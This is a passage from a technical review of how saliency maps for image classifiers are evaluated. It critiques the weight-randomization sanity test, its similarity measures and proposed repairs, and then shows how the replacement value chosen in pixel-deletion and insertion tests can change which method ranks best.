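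*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the later 2018 paper, dealt with the signs by reporting rank correlations and showing the maps both with and without absolute values. It did not fully deal with the zeros, because it describes no step that excludes black pixels from the MNIST correlations.

The paper uses a comparison with pure noise as its baseline for no similarity. But an Integrated Gradients map from a randomized network still contains the input image as a factor, so a comparison with the image multiplied by noise would be fairer. On digits, that comparison gives a similarity of 0.424 for absolute scores.

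The objection is a valid defense of Integrated Gradients only when people read the signed scores. The sign shows whether a feature raised or lowered the output relative to the reference, and this information is lost when the weights are randomized. Someone who looks at an absolute-value heatmap may still see much the same bird after randomization, so the original warning applies to them.

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports rank correlations with and without absolute values on 1,000 ImageNet images, and again finds Guided Backpropagation insensitive to randomization, whether or not the signs are kept. RectGrad, a stricter variant of the method, fails in the same way.

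### Taking the picture out of the map

If the factor x puts the image's structure into the map, a map computed without that factor should not show the structure. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this on an Inception network by computing Integrated Gradients both in the usual way and without the final multiplication, which leaves the average gradient along the path. From the third randomized layer onward, the maps without the factor looked random, while the usual maps still showed the structure of the image. The SSIM between original and randomized maps was almost twice as high with the factor as without it. The signed rank correlation was near zero for both versions from the first step.

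Adebayo and colleagues had computed SSIM on signed maps, so absolute values cannot explain why it stayed high for Integrated Gradients. Much of the similarity came from the factor.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST with shuffled labels. The usual maps, which are multiplied by the input, kept the input's structure, while maps without that factor looked random. The researchers also tried several other methods without the factor, including DeepLIFT. Those that don't modify the gradient's backward pass were all sensitive to the weights. Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so it fails for a different reason.

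They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor, which is sensible as a diagnosis. But if the factor is removed as a repair, the remaining average gradient no longer adds up to the change in output, and on a linear model it is simply the gradient. A user who wants to know how much each feature contributed needs the factor, even though it makes a method look worse in the randomization test.

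Gupta and Arora, in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, kept the factor and made a small change to gradient times input instead. They had noticed that the maps for different classes overlap. For a picture of a 3, the digit is clearly visible in the maps for 5 and 7 as well, and many pixels have positive scores in all of them. Their method, Competitive Gradient times Input (CGI), makes the classes compete for each pixel:

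1. Compute gradient times input for every class.
2. If a pixel's score for the chosen class is positive, keep it only if no other class has a higher score there.
3. If the score is negative, keep it only if no other class has a lower score there.
4. Set every other pixel to zero.

Suppose a pixel scores 0.4 for "3", 0.6 for "5" and −0.1 for "7". The map for "3" leaves the pixel out because its score for "5" is higher. If the score for "5" were 0.2, the pixel would keep its score of 0.4 in that map.

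In a random network with k classes, each class is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so Gupta and Arora put the chance that a pixel goes blank at 1 − 1/k. The chance is closer to 1 − 2/k, because a pixel is also kept if its score is negative and the lowest of all the classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 998 of every 1,000 pixels go blank, so the map is nearly empty as soon as any layer of VGG-19 is random.

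A trained network's map survives the competition between classes because its gradient is not random. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the gradient-times-input scores for a class add up to that class's output. A confident network gives the predicted class an output perhaps two or four times as high as the others, so that class has a larger total score to compete with. Gupta and Arora add that if each class concentrates its scores on 20% of the pixels, two classes would compete on only about 4% of them. But this calculation covers only one rival class, and ImageNet has 999. The VGG-19 maps they show are better evidence, because they look about as good as those from ordinary gradient times input. The same competition greatly reduced the outline of the bird in LRP maps on VGG-16. On MNIST, it removed the outline of the digit from the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels.

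All of this evidence consists of example maps judged by eye. None of the experiments measures whether the pixels that CGI keeps matter more to the trained network than those it drops. The competition also changes what the map explains. A patch of fur may raise the score for one dog breed but raise another breed's score slightly more. CGI then deletes the patch from the first breed's map, although the network used it. CGI shows that a rule that blanks the maps of random networks can pass the randomization test without direct evidence that the remaining pixel scores are more faithful. Gupta and Arora themselves call for subtler checks that disrupt the network less.

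### One experiment, cited as a pass and as a failure

Later papers describe the 2018 result for Integrated Gradients in incompatible ways. Kokhlikyan and colleagues say that the method fails on images, citing Adebayo and colleagues. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) write in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that it "suddenly passes" when the signs are kept, a finding they credit to Sundararajan and Taly. They also describe the original tests as using unsigned scores. This is true of the workshop paper, but the later paper reported results for both signed and unsigned scores.

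The July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey lists Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as passing both the weight test and the label test. Its only source for these entries is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reported mixed results for both methods, because the pictures stayed similar while the signed ranking changed. The survey's table has a symbol for partial results but uses it for the Grad-CAM family, not for Integrated Gradients.

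A pass is defensible if the comparison keeps the signs, and the survey does warn that results depend on implementation, architecture and dataset. Under the survey's own checklist, authors should state whether their scores are signed or absolute. The table would have been clearer if it had included this information, because whether these two methods pass depends on it.

### When the right map is the whole object

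The result also depends on the kind of data. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated their test on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify sentences as positive or negative, the maps changed after randomization both with and without the factor. BERT represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, and the token's score is the sum of those numbers' scores. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, and the numbers have no visible outline that could show through.

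They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. The comparison is loose because they relied mainly on SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also measured signed rank correlation for both, and the typical value was near zero in each case.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise a more basic objection to the choice of task in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a digit, which determines the label, so a faithful map of a trained network could reasonably highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, because the rest of the image is blank. The two maps could then be alike even if the saliency method has no fault. They suspect a similar effect on ImageNet, where the labelled object often stands alone in the centre of the picture.

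They express this as a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the image X, the model M (trained or random) and the saliency map S. The task determines what the trained model learns and which images appear, and the model and the image together determine the map. This creates a second route between model and map, M ← T → X → S, which runs through the task instead of through any effect of the model. A variable that influences both a cause and its supposed effect in this way is a confounder. Their remedy is to measure the effect of training separately for each task t and then average:

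Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Mₜ is the model trained on task t, M′ is the random model, and the last term is the probability that image x came from task t. The original test uses only ordinary tasks.

The point about tasks is sound, but "confounding" is a doubtful name for it. The second route passes through the image, and the test already blocks it by always comparing two maps of the same image. The task matters because it determines what the trained network has learned, and so how much its map should differ from a random network's. The original tests may have used tasks for which that difference is small.

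Yona and Greenfeld built tasks on which it should be large, and compared the plain gradient with Guided Backpropagation:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of an MNIST digit with probability one half and trained a network to detect the deletion, which it did perfectly.
- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
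- **Paired photographs.** They placed two small ImageNet pictures next to each other, one from a group of five classes such as espresso and banana, the other from a group such as baboon and payphone. The label was always the class of the picture from the first group. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 77% after further training on the pairs.

Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on all of them. On undamaged digits, Guided Backpropagation's map for the network that detects missing halves was clearly different from its map for a random network. With the added shapes, both methods highlighted whichever object determined the label. For a pair showing an espresso and a baboon, the maps for the network trained on pairs highlighted only the espresso, while those for the random and pretrained networks highlighted both pictures. As with CGI, the evidence is example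 maps, without similarity scores.

### Whether a pass on one task excuses a failure on another

These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation's maps are independent of the model, because one task on which the maps change is enough to disprove it. The results do not show that the maps are reliable on the tasks where they stayed the same. For example, a radiologist whose network classifies X-rays learns little about the reliability of its maps from the method's success on half digits.

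The results are also compatible with Sixt and colleagues' narrower criticism that Guided Backpropagation neglects the later layers, because a method that responded only to early layers could pass all the comparisons. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with entirely random ones, so the early layers differed as well. The two networks in the added-shapes experiment were separate models and could have learned different filters from the first layer up. Further training on the paired photographs would normally adjust the early layers too.

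The theory of Guided Backpropagation helps to explain why the task matters so much. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* extends Nie and colleagues' proof that a random network's map approximates the input image to a family of methods that includes RectGrad and positive-only LRP, with weaker assumptions about the random weights. If the random network's map shows roughly the whole picture, the test can detect a change only when the trained network's map shows less than that. The trained network's map shows nearly the whole picture when the task uses whole digits, but it should show less when the task uses half digits or paired photographs. The task therefore affects how visible the copying of the input is, but the copying is a property of the method.

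Yona and Greenfeld do not reject the principle behind the test, but they conclude that the condition, carefully applied, may be too weak to separate the existing methods, since both methods they tried satisfy it. Their own criterion weakens it further, because a method that changes on one task can have a non-zero average even if it does not change on any of the others. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of saliency methods for time series, keeps the randomization test but cautions against relying on it alone to compare methods.

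A sharper version of Yona and Greenfeld's experiment would keep the network fixed and change only the output the map is meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues came close to this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, where positive-only LRP gave nearly the same map whichever animal it was explaining. The photograph contains two objects, as Yona and Greenfeld's tasks do, so the choice of task can't explain that failure.

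## Noise and layer order in the randomization test, and attempts to repair it

Guided Backpropagation does badly in the randomization test but well in occlusion tests, where researchers hide the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and record how the trained network's prediction changes. Binder and colleagues, several of whom created LRP, ran both tests on three ImageNet classifiers. For the occlusion test, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one at a time. Blurring the top patches from Guided Backpropagation or several LRP variants lowered the prediction much more than blurring those from the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. In the randomization test, however, Guided Backpropagation did worse than those last three methods.

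*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports a similar occlusion result on VGG-16. Zimmermann and Loho replaced pixels with the mean colour in order of saliency and measured the area under the curve of the class-score drop over the first 20% of pixels. Guided Backpropagation scored 2.30, Integrated Gradients 1.85 and a random ranking 1.59. The comparison slightly favours Guided Backpropagation, because they used validation images to choose the layer at which to compute its maps but did not do this for Integrated Gradients.

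Either the occlusion test or the randomization test could be at fault. Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that its results depend on the replacement value. But they attribute the conflict mainly to the randomization test, arguing that noise makes a method look sensitive to the weights and that even a faithful map should change only partly when the weights are randomized.

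### How noise lowers the similarity

The argument about noise starts from the formula for SSIM. For the same patch in two maps A and B,

SSIM = [(2·μA·μB + C₁) / (μA² + μB² + C₁)] · [(2·σAB + C₂) / (σA² + σB² + C₂)]

Here μA and μB are the mean scores in the patch, σA² and σB² are the variances of the scores, and σAB is their covariance, which is positive if the two maps tend to be high at the same pixels. C₁ and C₂ are small constants.

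Suppose both variances are 1, C₂ = 0.01, and the means are equal, which makes the first factor 1. A covariance of 0.6 then gives a similarity of (1.2 + 0.01) / 2.01, or about 0.6. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, which gives 0.01 / 2.01, or about 0.005. The randomization test counts low similarity as a good result, so pure noise gets a nearly perfect score.

A method that is only partly noisy also benefits. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each of the two maps with a covariance of 0.6 leaves the covariance unchanged but raises both variances from 1 to 2. The SSIM falls by half, to 1.21 / 4.01, or about 0.3, although the informative part of the map depends on the weights exactly as before.

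Binder and colleagues proved that, among pairs of maps whose covariance is not negative, expected SSIM and expected Spearman rank correlation are both lowest when the covariance is zero. Mean squared error has the same problem. If both maps are scaled to an average squared score of 1, two unrelated maps with zero means have an expected error of 2, the maximum for such maps without negative covariance. In their experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2. Switching to another common similarity measure therefore doesn't solve the problem.

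Real gradient maps look noisy. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient changes so abruptly that its statistics resemble those of noise, an effect called gradient shattering. Binder and colleagues expect gradient times input to show the same effect, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to show it to a lesser degree.

Calling these fluctuations noise is debatable, because the gradient is the exact derivative of the trained network. If the derivative jumps from pixel to pixel, a faithful map should too. But the similarity score cannot separate changes in these jumps from changes in anything a user would call the network's reasoning, which is a good reason not to rank methods by it. This limitation helps explain why the gradient does so well in the randomization test, but not why Guided Backpropagation's maps stay so similar.

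### What should survive when only the upper layers are random

The cascading test starts at the output, so for most of its steps the lower layers are still intact. Binder and colleagues write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g the randomized upper part. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever g is.
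2. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization.
3. The two maps share these low-scoring pixels, so their similarity should stay above zero.

Their evidence comes from VGG-16. They kept the network intact up to layer 12, randomized everything above it, and made LRP maps with five sets of random weights. Facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out both before and after randomization, while a lake surface and grass were marked irrelevant in both cases. A map that explained only the summed activations at layer 12 showed a related pattern.

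These maps are weak evidence for the argument, because LRP is one of the methods in dispute. The researchers used a version that gives extra weight to positive contributions in the convolutional layers, and Sixt and colleagues showed that such rules can lose information from the later layers. That loss would also produce similar maps before and after randomization. A more direct check would be to alter the lake's pixels and measure whether the activations at layer 12 change.

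Binder and colleagues make a related argument about the features that φ does detect. Suppose a unit just above the intact layers receives some strong activations, each at least K times as large as any of the weak ones, and gets new weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the strong activations together contribute a positive amount, the chance that the weak ones contribute at least as much is no more than

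1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √r), where r is the number of weak activations divided by the number of strong ones

For K = 5 and equal numbers of weak and strong activations, this probability is about 6%. With nine times as many weak activations as strong ones, it is about 17%. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers are therefore likely to dominate the map even after the layers above are randomized. The proof covers a single unit. The researchers also calculated low probabilities using average activations from three trained networks, but for whole networks they rely on example maps.

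Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, are another reason for a map to stay similar. ResNet-34 has many of them. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near its output, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. They then split the map into two parts. The part that passed through the skip connection was practically unchanged, while the part that passed through the randomized layer changed greatly but was too weak to affect the whole. They describe the network approximately as

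f(x) ≈ A(x, random weights) + B(x)

B does not depend on the randomized weights, so a faithful map should keep B's contribution.

This is convincing when a single layer is random, but less so for the cascading version of the test. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tracked the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 during cascading randomization. Accuracy fell to about 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, after the first layer they randomized, whether they started from the top or the bottom. Even if φ is intact, a network that guesses at random no longer uses its features as it did before.

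In a faithful map, pixels that φ ignores should therefore stay near zero when the output layer is randomized, but a feature that used to support a class may now count against it. That should disrupt the ranking by signed score more than the ranking by absolute value. Binder and colleagues agree that the test is especially misleading with absolute scores, which fits the earlier objection about signs.

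### When every layer is random

The argument about ignored pixels cannot defend Guided Backpropagation at the last step of the cascading test, because no trained lower layers remain. Skip connections cannot explain the failure on VGG-16, which has none. At that last step, the argument about strong activations applies only to the image itself, so the resulting similarity reflects the image rather than anything the network has learned. Nie and colleagues proved that Guided Backpropagation approximately copies the input in a random convolutional network, which explains the similarity more specifically.

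The order of the layers also cannot explain why Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for different classes in a single trained network, where no layer is random.

Binder and colleagues do not reject the principle that changing the weights should change the map. They would use the similarity score only as a pass-or-fail test of whether randomization has an effect, not to choose between methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps changed to some degree for every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, so they count them all as passing. Even a barely visible change could therefore be enough to pass, since neither paper sets a minimum.

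Binder and colleagues also suggest comparing only pixels to which the intact layers respond, or leaving out the part of the map that passes through skip connections. They admit that these refinements are hard to define formally or have to be designed for each architecture. They doubt that randomizing from the top measures anything useful about a well-trained network. But the test does matter for debugging, because a developer may look at a map to find out whether the network is well trained.

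### Starting from the bottom

Another suggestion is to randomize the layers from the bottom up, so that the features in the lower layers disappear first. Hedström and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, tried this on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The similarity fell faster for every method, and the methods differed less. Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected when randomization started from the top, looked more sensitive to the weights. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

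Hedström and colleagues argue that randomizing from the bottom disrupts the model's reasoning more thoroughly. In a supporting experiment, they randomized only the first or only the last layer and measured how much LRP's scores changed inside the network. Randomizing the first layer changed the scores at both an intermediate layer and the output, while randomizing the last layer changed only the output scores, and changed them less than randomizing the first layer did.

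The result for Guided Backpropagation also fits a less favourable explanation. If its maps depend mainly on the early layers, as Nie and colleagues' experiments indicate, randomizing those layers first should change the maps quickly. Randomizing from the top tests whether a map depends on the layers that distinguish between classes, so a method that fails this test is not cleared by a good result when randomization starts from the bottom.

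### Averaging out the noise

Hedström and colleagues propose two new versions of the test. The first, Smooth MPRT, averages each method's maps over N noisy copies of the input before comparing them:

score = SSIM((1/N) · Σₙ eₙ, (1/N) · Σₙ êₙ)

where eₙ is the map of the n-th copy from the trained network and êₙ the map of the same copy from the randomized one. They tried up to 300 copies and recommend 50, because the results changed little beyond that.

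On 1,000 ImageNet images, averaging greatly raised the similarity for the gradient and SmoothGrad but hardly changed it for Guided Backpropagation or positive-only LRP, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. However, the largest SSIM gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. This experiment randomized the layers from the bottom up, so the remaining gap cannot come from leaving the lower layers intact during most of the test.

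Averaging also changes which method is tested, because averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of the input produces a SmoothGrad map. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure blurs the distinction between the gradient and SmoothGrad, and that removing noise could make the results unrepresentative of the maps people see. Averaging also requires 50 times as many maps.

### Measuring entropy instead of similarity

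The other version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into B bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

H(e) = −Σ p_b · log p_b

where p_b is the share of pixels in bin b. Entropy is low when most pixels fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. The test result is the relative rise in entropy after every layer becomes random:

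score = (H(ê) − H(e)) / H(e)

Suppose each map has ten pixels, sorted into four bins. In the trained network's map, the bins hold 7, 1, 1 and 1 pixels, which gives an entropy of 0.94. In the random network's map, they hold 3, 3, 2 and 2, which gives 1.37. The score is (1.37 − 0.94) / 0.94, or about 0.45. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to have a positive score because a random network should produce a less informative map.

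The comparison used 100 bins and covered ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on small networks with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method ranked first in every setting, and no method's maps reached the entropy of a random map, even after full randomization. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. A control that used random scores ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some cases LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below it.

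Entropy also has biases. It is computed from a histogram of the scores, which ignores their positions, so shuffling all the pixels leaves it unchanged. If randomization moved the highlighted region from a dog to the sky without changing the distribution of scores, the measured change would be zero, as if the map had stayed the same.

The result also depends on how complex the original map was. With 100 bins, entropy cannot exceed log 100, or about 4.6, so a method whose original map has an entropy of 2 can score up to 1.3, while one that starts at 4 can score at most 0.15. Hedström and colleagues say that dividing by the original entropy makes methods more comparable, but it also limits how high methods with noisy original maps can score. This test can therefore penalize the noisy maps that the original test favours.

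This may partly explain Guided Backpropagation's rise. Its map of a random network includes background that its map of the trained network leaves out, which could spread the scores over more bins and raise the entropy. If so, the method would gain credit for copying the image, the fault that the randomization test exposed. Hedström and colleagues do not test this, though they note that the result may vary with the size of the object in the image and the number of bins.

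They checked how reliable each version of the test is. A reliable test should give stable results after small disturbances to the inputs or the model, and different results after severe ones. They combined these two properties into a score from 0 to 1 and calculated it for 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods. The entropy version scored highest in nine and the averaging version in seven, so the original never came first, but the differences were often small. For one group of methods on VGG-16, the three versions scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650. No version scored above 0.74 in any combination.

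### How researchers used the test in 2026

Many papers still use the test, with different similarity measures and different standards for passing. Zimmermann and Loho cite Binder and colleagues' objections and call the test a "complementary diagnostic tool". They randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps in three ways:

| Method | Signed rank correlation | HOG correlation | SSIM |
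|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.365 | 0.716 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |

DeconvNet's map did not change when measured by rank correlation, but it changed more than the maps from DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients when measured by SSIM. A change in scale could explain the difference. If randomization multiplied every score by 0.2, the ranking would stay the same, but SSIM would fall to (0.4 + 0.01) / (1.04 + 0.01), or about 0.39, for a map with a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and C₂ = 0.01.

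Zimmermann and Loho also use the similarity scores to rank methods, which Binder and colleagues advise against. They report that their own methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, have substantially lower similarities than all the baselines and therefore depend exceptionally strongly on the learned weights. Their SSIM results support the claim about similarity, but their rank correlation results do not, because gradient times input scored 0.082, lower than every version of their methods.

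Cosine similarity can also mislead in the opposite direction. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests explanations for a medical image classifier, reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the classifier's built-in maps before and after full randomization. But the rank correlation between the two maps' patch scores was negative, and the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, about chance. When all scores are positive and nearly equal, the cosine is high regardless of their order. For example, the maps (1.1, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −1.

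*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues on how activation scales and structure from the input survive when layers are randomized from the top. Instead, it reports HOG and the rank correlation of absolute scores for fully randomized networks. Full randomization is a sensible response, since the problem comes from the layers left intact. But intact layers affect every similarity measure, so they aren't a good reason to drop SSIM in particular. Noise also lowers both SSIM and the rank correlation.

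*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, shows that a verdict can depend heavily on the intermediate steps. After the researchers randomized the classifier and the last block of layers, the rank correlation was 0.81 for SmoothGrad and 0.37 for Grad-CAM. They conclude that SmoothGrad "partly fails" because low-level image structure determines much of its map. But after they randomized the whole network, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.18. SmoothGrad's correlation was high when the lower layers were still trained, so its map may have reflected what those layers had learned.

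In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) randomized ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. They treat a larger change as evidence that the maps depend more on the learned weights. For a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, the change was 0.85 for the gradient and 0.59 for Grad-CAM. For one pretrained on ImageNet, it was 0.998 and 0.90. Noise could account for some of the gradient's increase, since they describe the pretrained network's gradient maps as visually noisy. Noise is less likely to explain the increase for Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth.

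Other papers use the test only to check whether a method depends on the weights at all. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can look like edge detector output. The paper randomizes every layer and repeats the whole procedure on 100 ImageNet images. The correlation between the old and new maps was 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by only 4%. This is good evidence that the method is not just an edge detector.

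*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to models of the Earth's weather and climate, adds two useful safeguards to the randomization test. It repeats the randomization with five sets of weights and reports the result for the set whose map is most like the trained model's, so a method cannot pass because of one lucky draw. It also compares the trained model's map with the input, which can show whether the map mostly copies the input.

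## Deleting and inserting pixels: how the replacement value can pick the winner

The randomization test can show that a saliency map depends on a network's weights, but not that the highlighted pixels matter to the trained network. A more direct check is to remove those pixels and measure how the output changes. If a map ranks a dog's muzzle highest and the class score barely moves when the muzzle is removed, the map is probably wrong. But removed pixels need replacement values, and the choice of value can determine which saliency method scores best.

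### Pixel flipping

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, described the general form of the test. An earlier version inverted, or "flipped", single pixels in black-and-white images, which is why many papers call it pixel flipping. The procedure is:

1. Rank the regions of an image by saliency.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region and run the network again.
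3. Replace the next region as well, and continue for L steps.
4. Average the drop in output over all steps and all images.

For one image, the result is

(1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after k replacements. A large value means that the output fell early, so the map put important regions first.

Samek and colleagues filled 100 squares of 9×9 pixels, or 15.7% of each picture, with random colours. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP scored highest on all three, ahead of DeconvNet and the gradient. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the gradient did worse than a random ranking. Samek and colleagues suggest this happened because the classifier had been trained on a different dataset, so the photographs differed from its training data before any pixels were replaced.

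All five researchers had also helped create LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour LRP, because the test assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance and doesn't use LRP's rule for dividing up the output. Their evidence for the choice of replacement is less neutral, because it comes only from LRP maps. They compared uniform random colours, random colours that match the statistics of real images, the average colour at each position, and a blur. Blurring regions disrupted the network little and average colours somewhat more, while both kinds of random colour separated the highest-ranked regions from the lowest-ranked ones much better. The comparison therefore doesn't show that random colours are equally suitable for testing other methods.

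### The deletion and insertion scores

The versions in widest use come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, the paper that introduced the masking method of that name. To compute the deletion score, they set pixels to zero in order of saliency, a fixed number at a time, until the whole image is blank. After each step they record the probability of the predicted class. To compute the insertion score, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in the same order. Both scores are areas under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels changed:

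deletion = (1/n) · Σₖ f(image with its top k pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/n) · Σₖ f(replacement image with the top k pixels restored)

Here n is the number of steps. A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for the insertion score but not for the deletion score. If they restored pixels onto a blank canvas, the outline of the restored region could itself look like an object, and an oval region might make the network predict "balloon". A blurred canvas avoids sharp outlines. But blurring is a poor way to delete small regions, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but as a result the two scores differ in what fills the gaps as well as in whether pixels are removed or restored.

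If both tests use the same replacement value, inserting the most important pixels first produces the same images as deleting the least important first. For example, an image with only its top 30% of pixels restored is missing the bottom 70%. Deletion therefore mainly tests whether a map ranks the right pixels highest, while insertion mainly tests whether the lowest-ranked pixels are unnecessary.

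### Reversing the result on a linear model

In the earlier example of f(x) = x1 + 3·x2 at (6, 1), gradient times input ranks x1 first and the gradient ranks x2 first. Which ranking does better in the test depends on the replacement value. Setting a feature to zero changes the output more for x1, but shifting it by 0.5 changes the output more for x2 (1.5, against 0.5 for x1). The table shows the output as the features change one after the other, with the area under each curve in brackets.

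| Change to each feature | x1 first | x2 first | Lower area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 9, 3, 0 (3.75) | 9, 6, 0 (5.25) | Gradient times input |
| Lower by 0.5 | 9, 8.5, 7 (8.25) | 9, 7.5, 7 (7.75) | Gradient |
| Raise by 0.5 | 9, 9.5, 11 (9.75) | 9, 10.5, 11 (10.25) | Gradient times input |

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version for linear models with any number of features. When deleted features are replaced with zero, ranking features by weight times value, wᵢ·xᵢ, gives the lowest deletion score. With d features, the first one deleted lowers the output at all d steps, the second at d − 1 steps, and so on, so the area under the deletion curve is smallest when the largest contributions are deleted first. Gradient times input, occlusion and RISE all produce this ranking on a linear model, as does Integrated Gradients with zero as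 its reference.

Their other proposition is about a test that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each "removed" feature. They claim that the gradient and SmoothGrad then have the lowest deletion score, but as stated the claim has the wrong sign. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to feature i raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average, and a ranking that starts with the largest weights gets the highest deletion score, as in the last row of the table. The claim is correct if the test subtracts the noise or, for positive weights, if it measures the size of the change and ignores its direction. The same correction applies to their result for insertion.

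With that correction, their conclusion holds. The replacement value can determine which methods are optimal even on a linear model, where nobody disputes how the output is computed.

### Eleven replacement schemes on a real network

Picard and colleagues tested over 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven schemes for replacing deleted pixels. Some schemes fill the gap with noise and others with a single colour, such as black or the average colour of the dataset. The rest shuffle pixels or scramble the image's spatial frequencies. The methods' ranking on the deletion test varied so much between schemes that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the right scheme.

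The insertion ranking was much steadier, but Picard and colleagues argue that this steadiness comes from a flaw in the test. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by comparing its features inside the network with those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were mostly out-of-distribution, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values. In their view, it rewards whichever method makes the image familiar to the network in the fewest steps, and the same methods do this well under most schemes.

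The 80% figures are stronger evidence against insertion than for deletion. A deletion curve starts at the full class score, so most of its area comes from the early steps, when the image is still nearly intact. The ranking of methods depends on where their curves differ, which may not be where most of the area lies. Deletion also produced the unstable rankings.

Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with nine schemes and 6,000 maps. Deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet-50, and the insertion ranking depended more on the replacement than it had on that network.

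*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts far from it. The paper adds that sharp maps do better on deletion, and spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring in more secondary information early. The evidence comes from computing the paper's own method on coarser and finer grids, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a small network, MobileNetV2. This pattern could explain why RISE does so well on insertion and why the paper's own method does best on deletion, which is also the score the paper recommends.

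The result can also depend on how scattered the top-ranked pixels are. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the output falls in pixel flipping for two reasons: information is lost, and isolated altered pixels make the image unfamiliar to the network. A map that ranks scattered specks highest may therefore beat one that ranks a compact patch highest, even if the network relied on the patch. The study's experiments used both zeros and random noise as replacements, with random masking for comparison.

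### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the information in a region while keeping the image similar to the network's training data. They measured removal by the drop in the class scores, taken before conversion to probabilities, and similarity by the distance to the nearest training image. Among the ordinary schemes, those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. Several of the replacements were not neutral even on their own, since the ResNet-50 often predicted a class with high confidence when an image contained nothing but replacement values.

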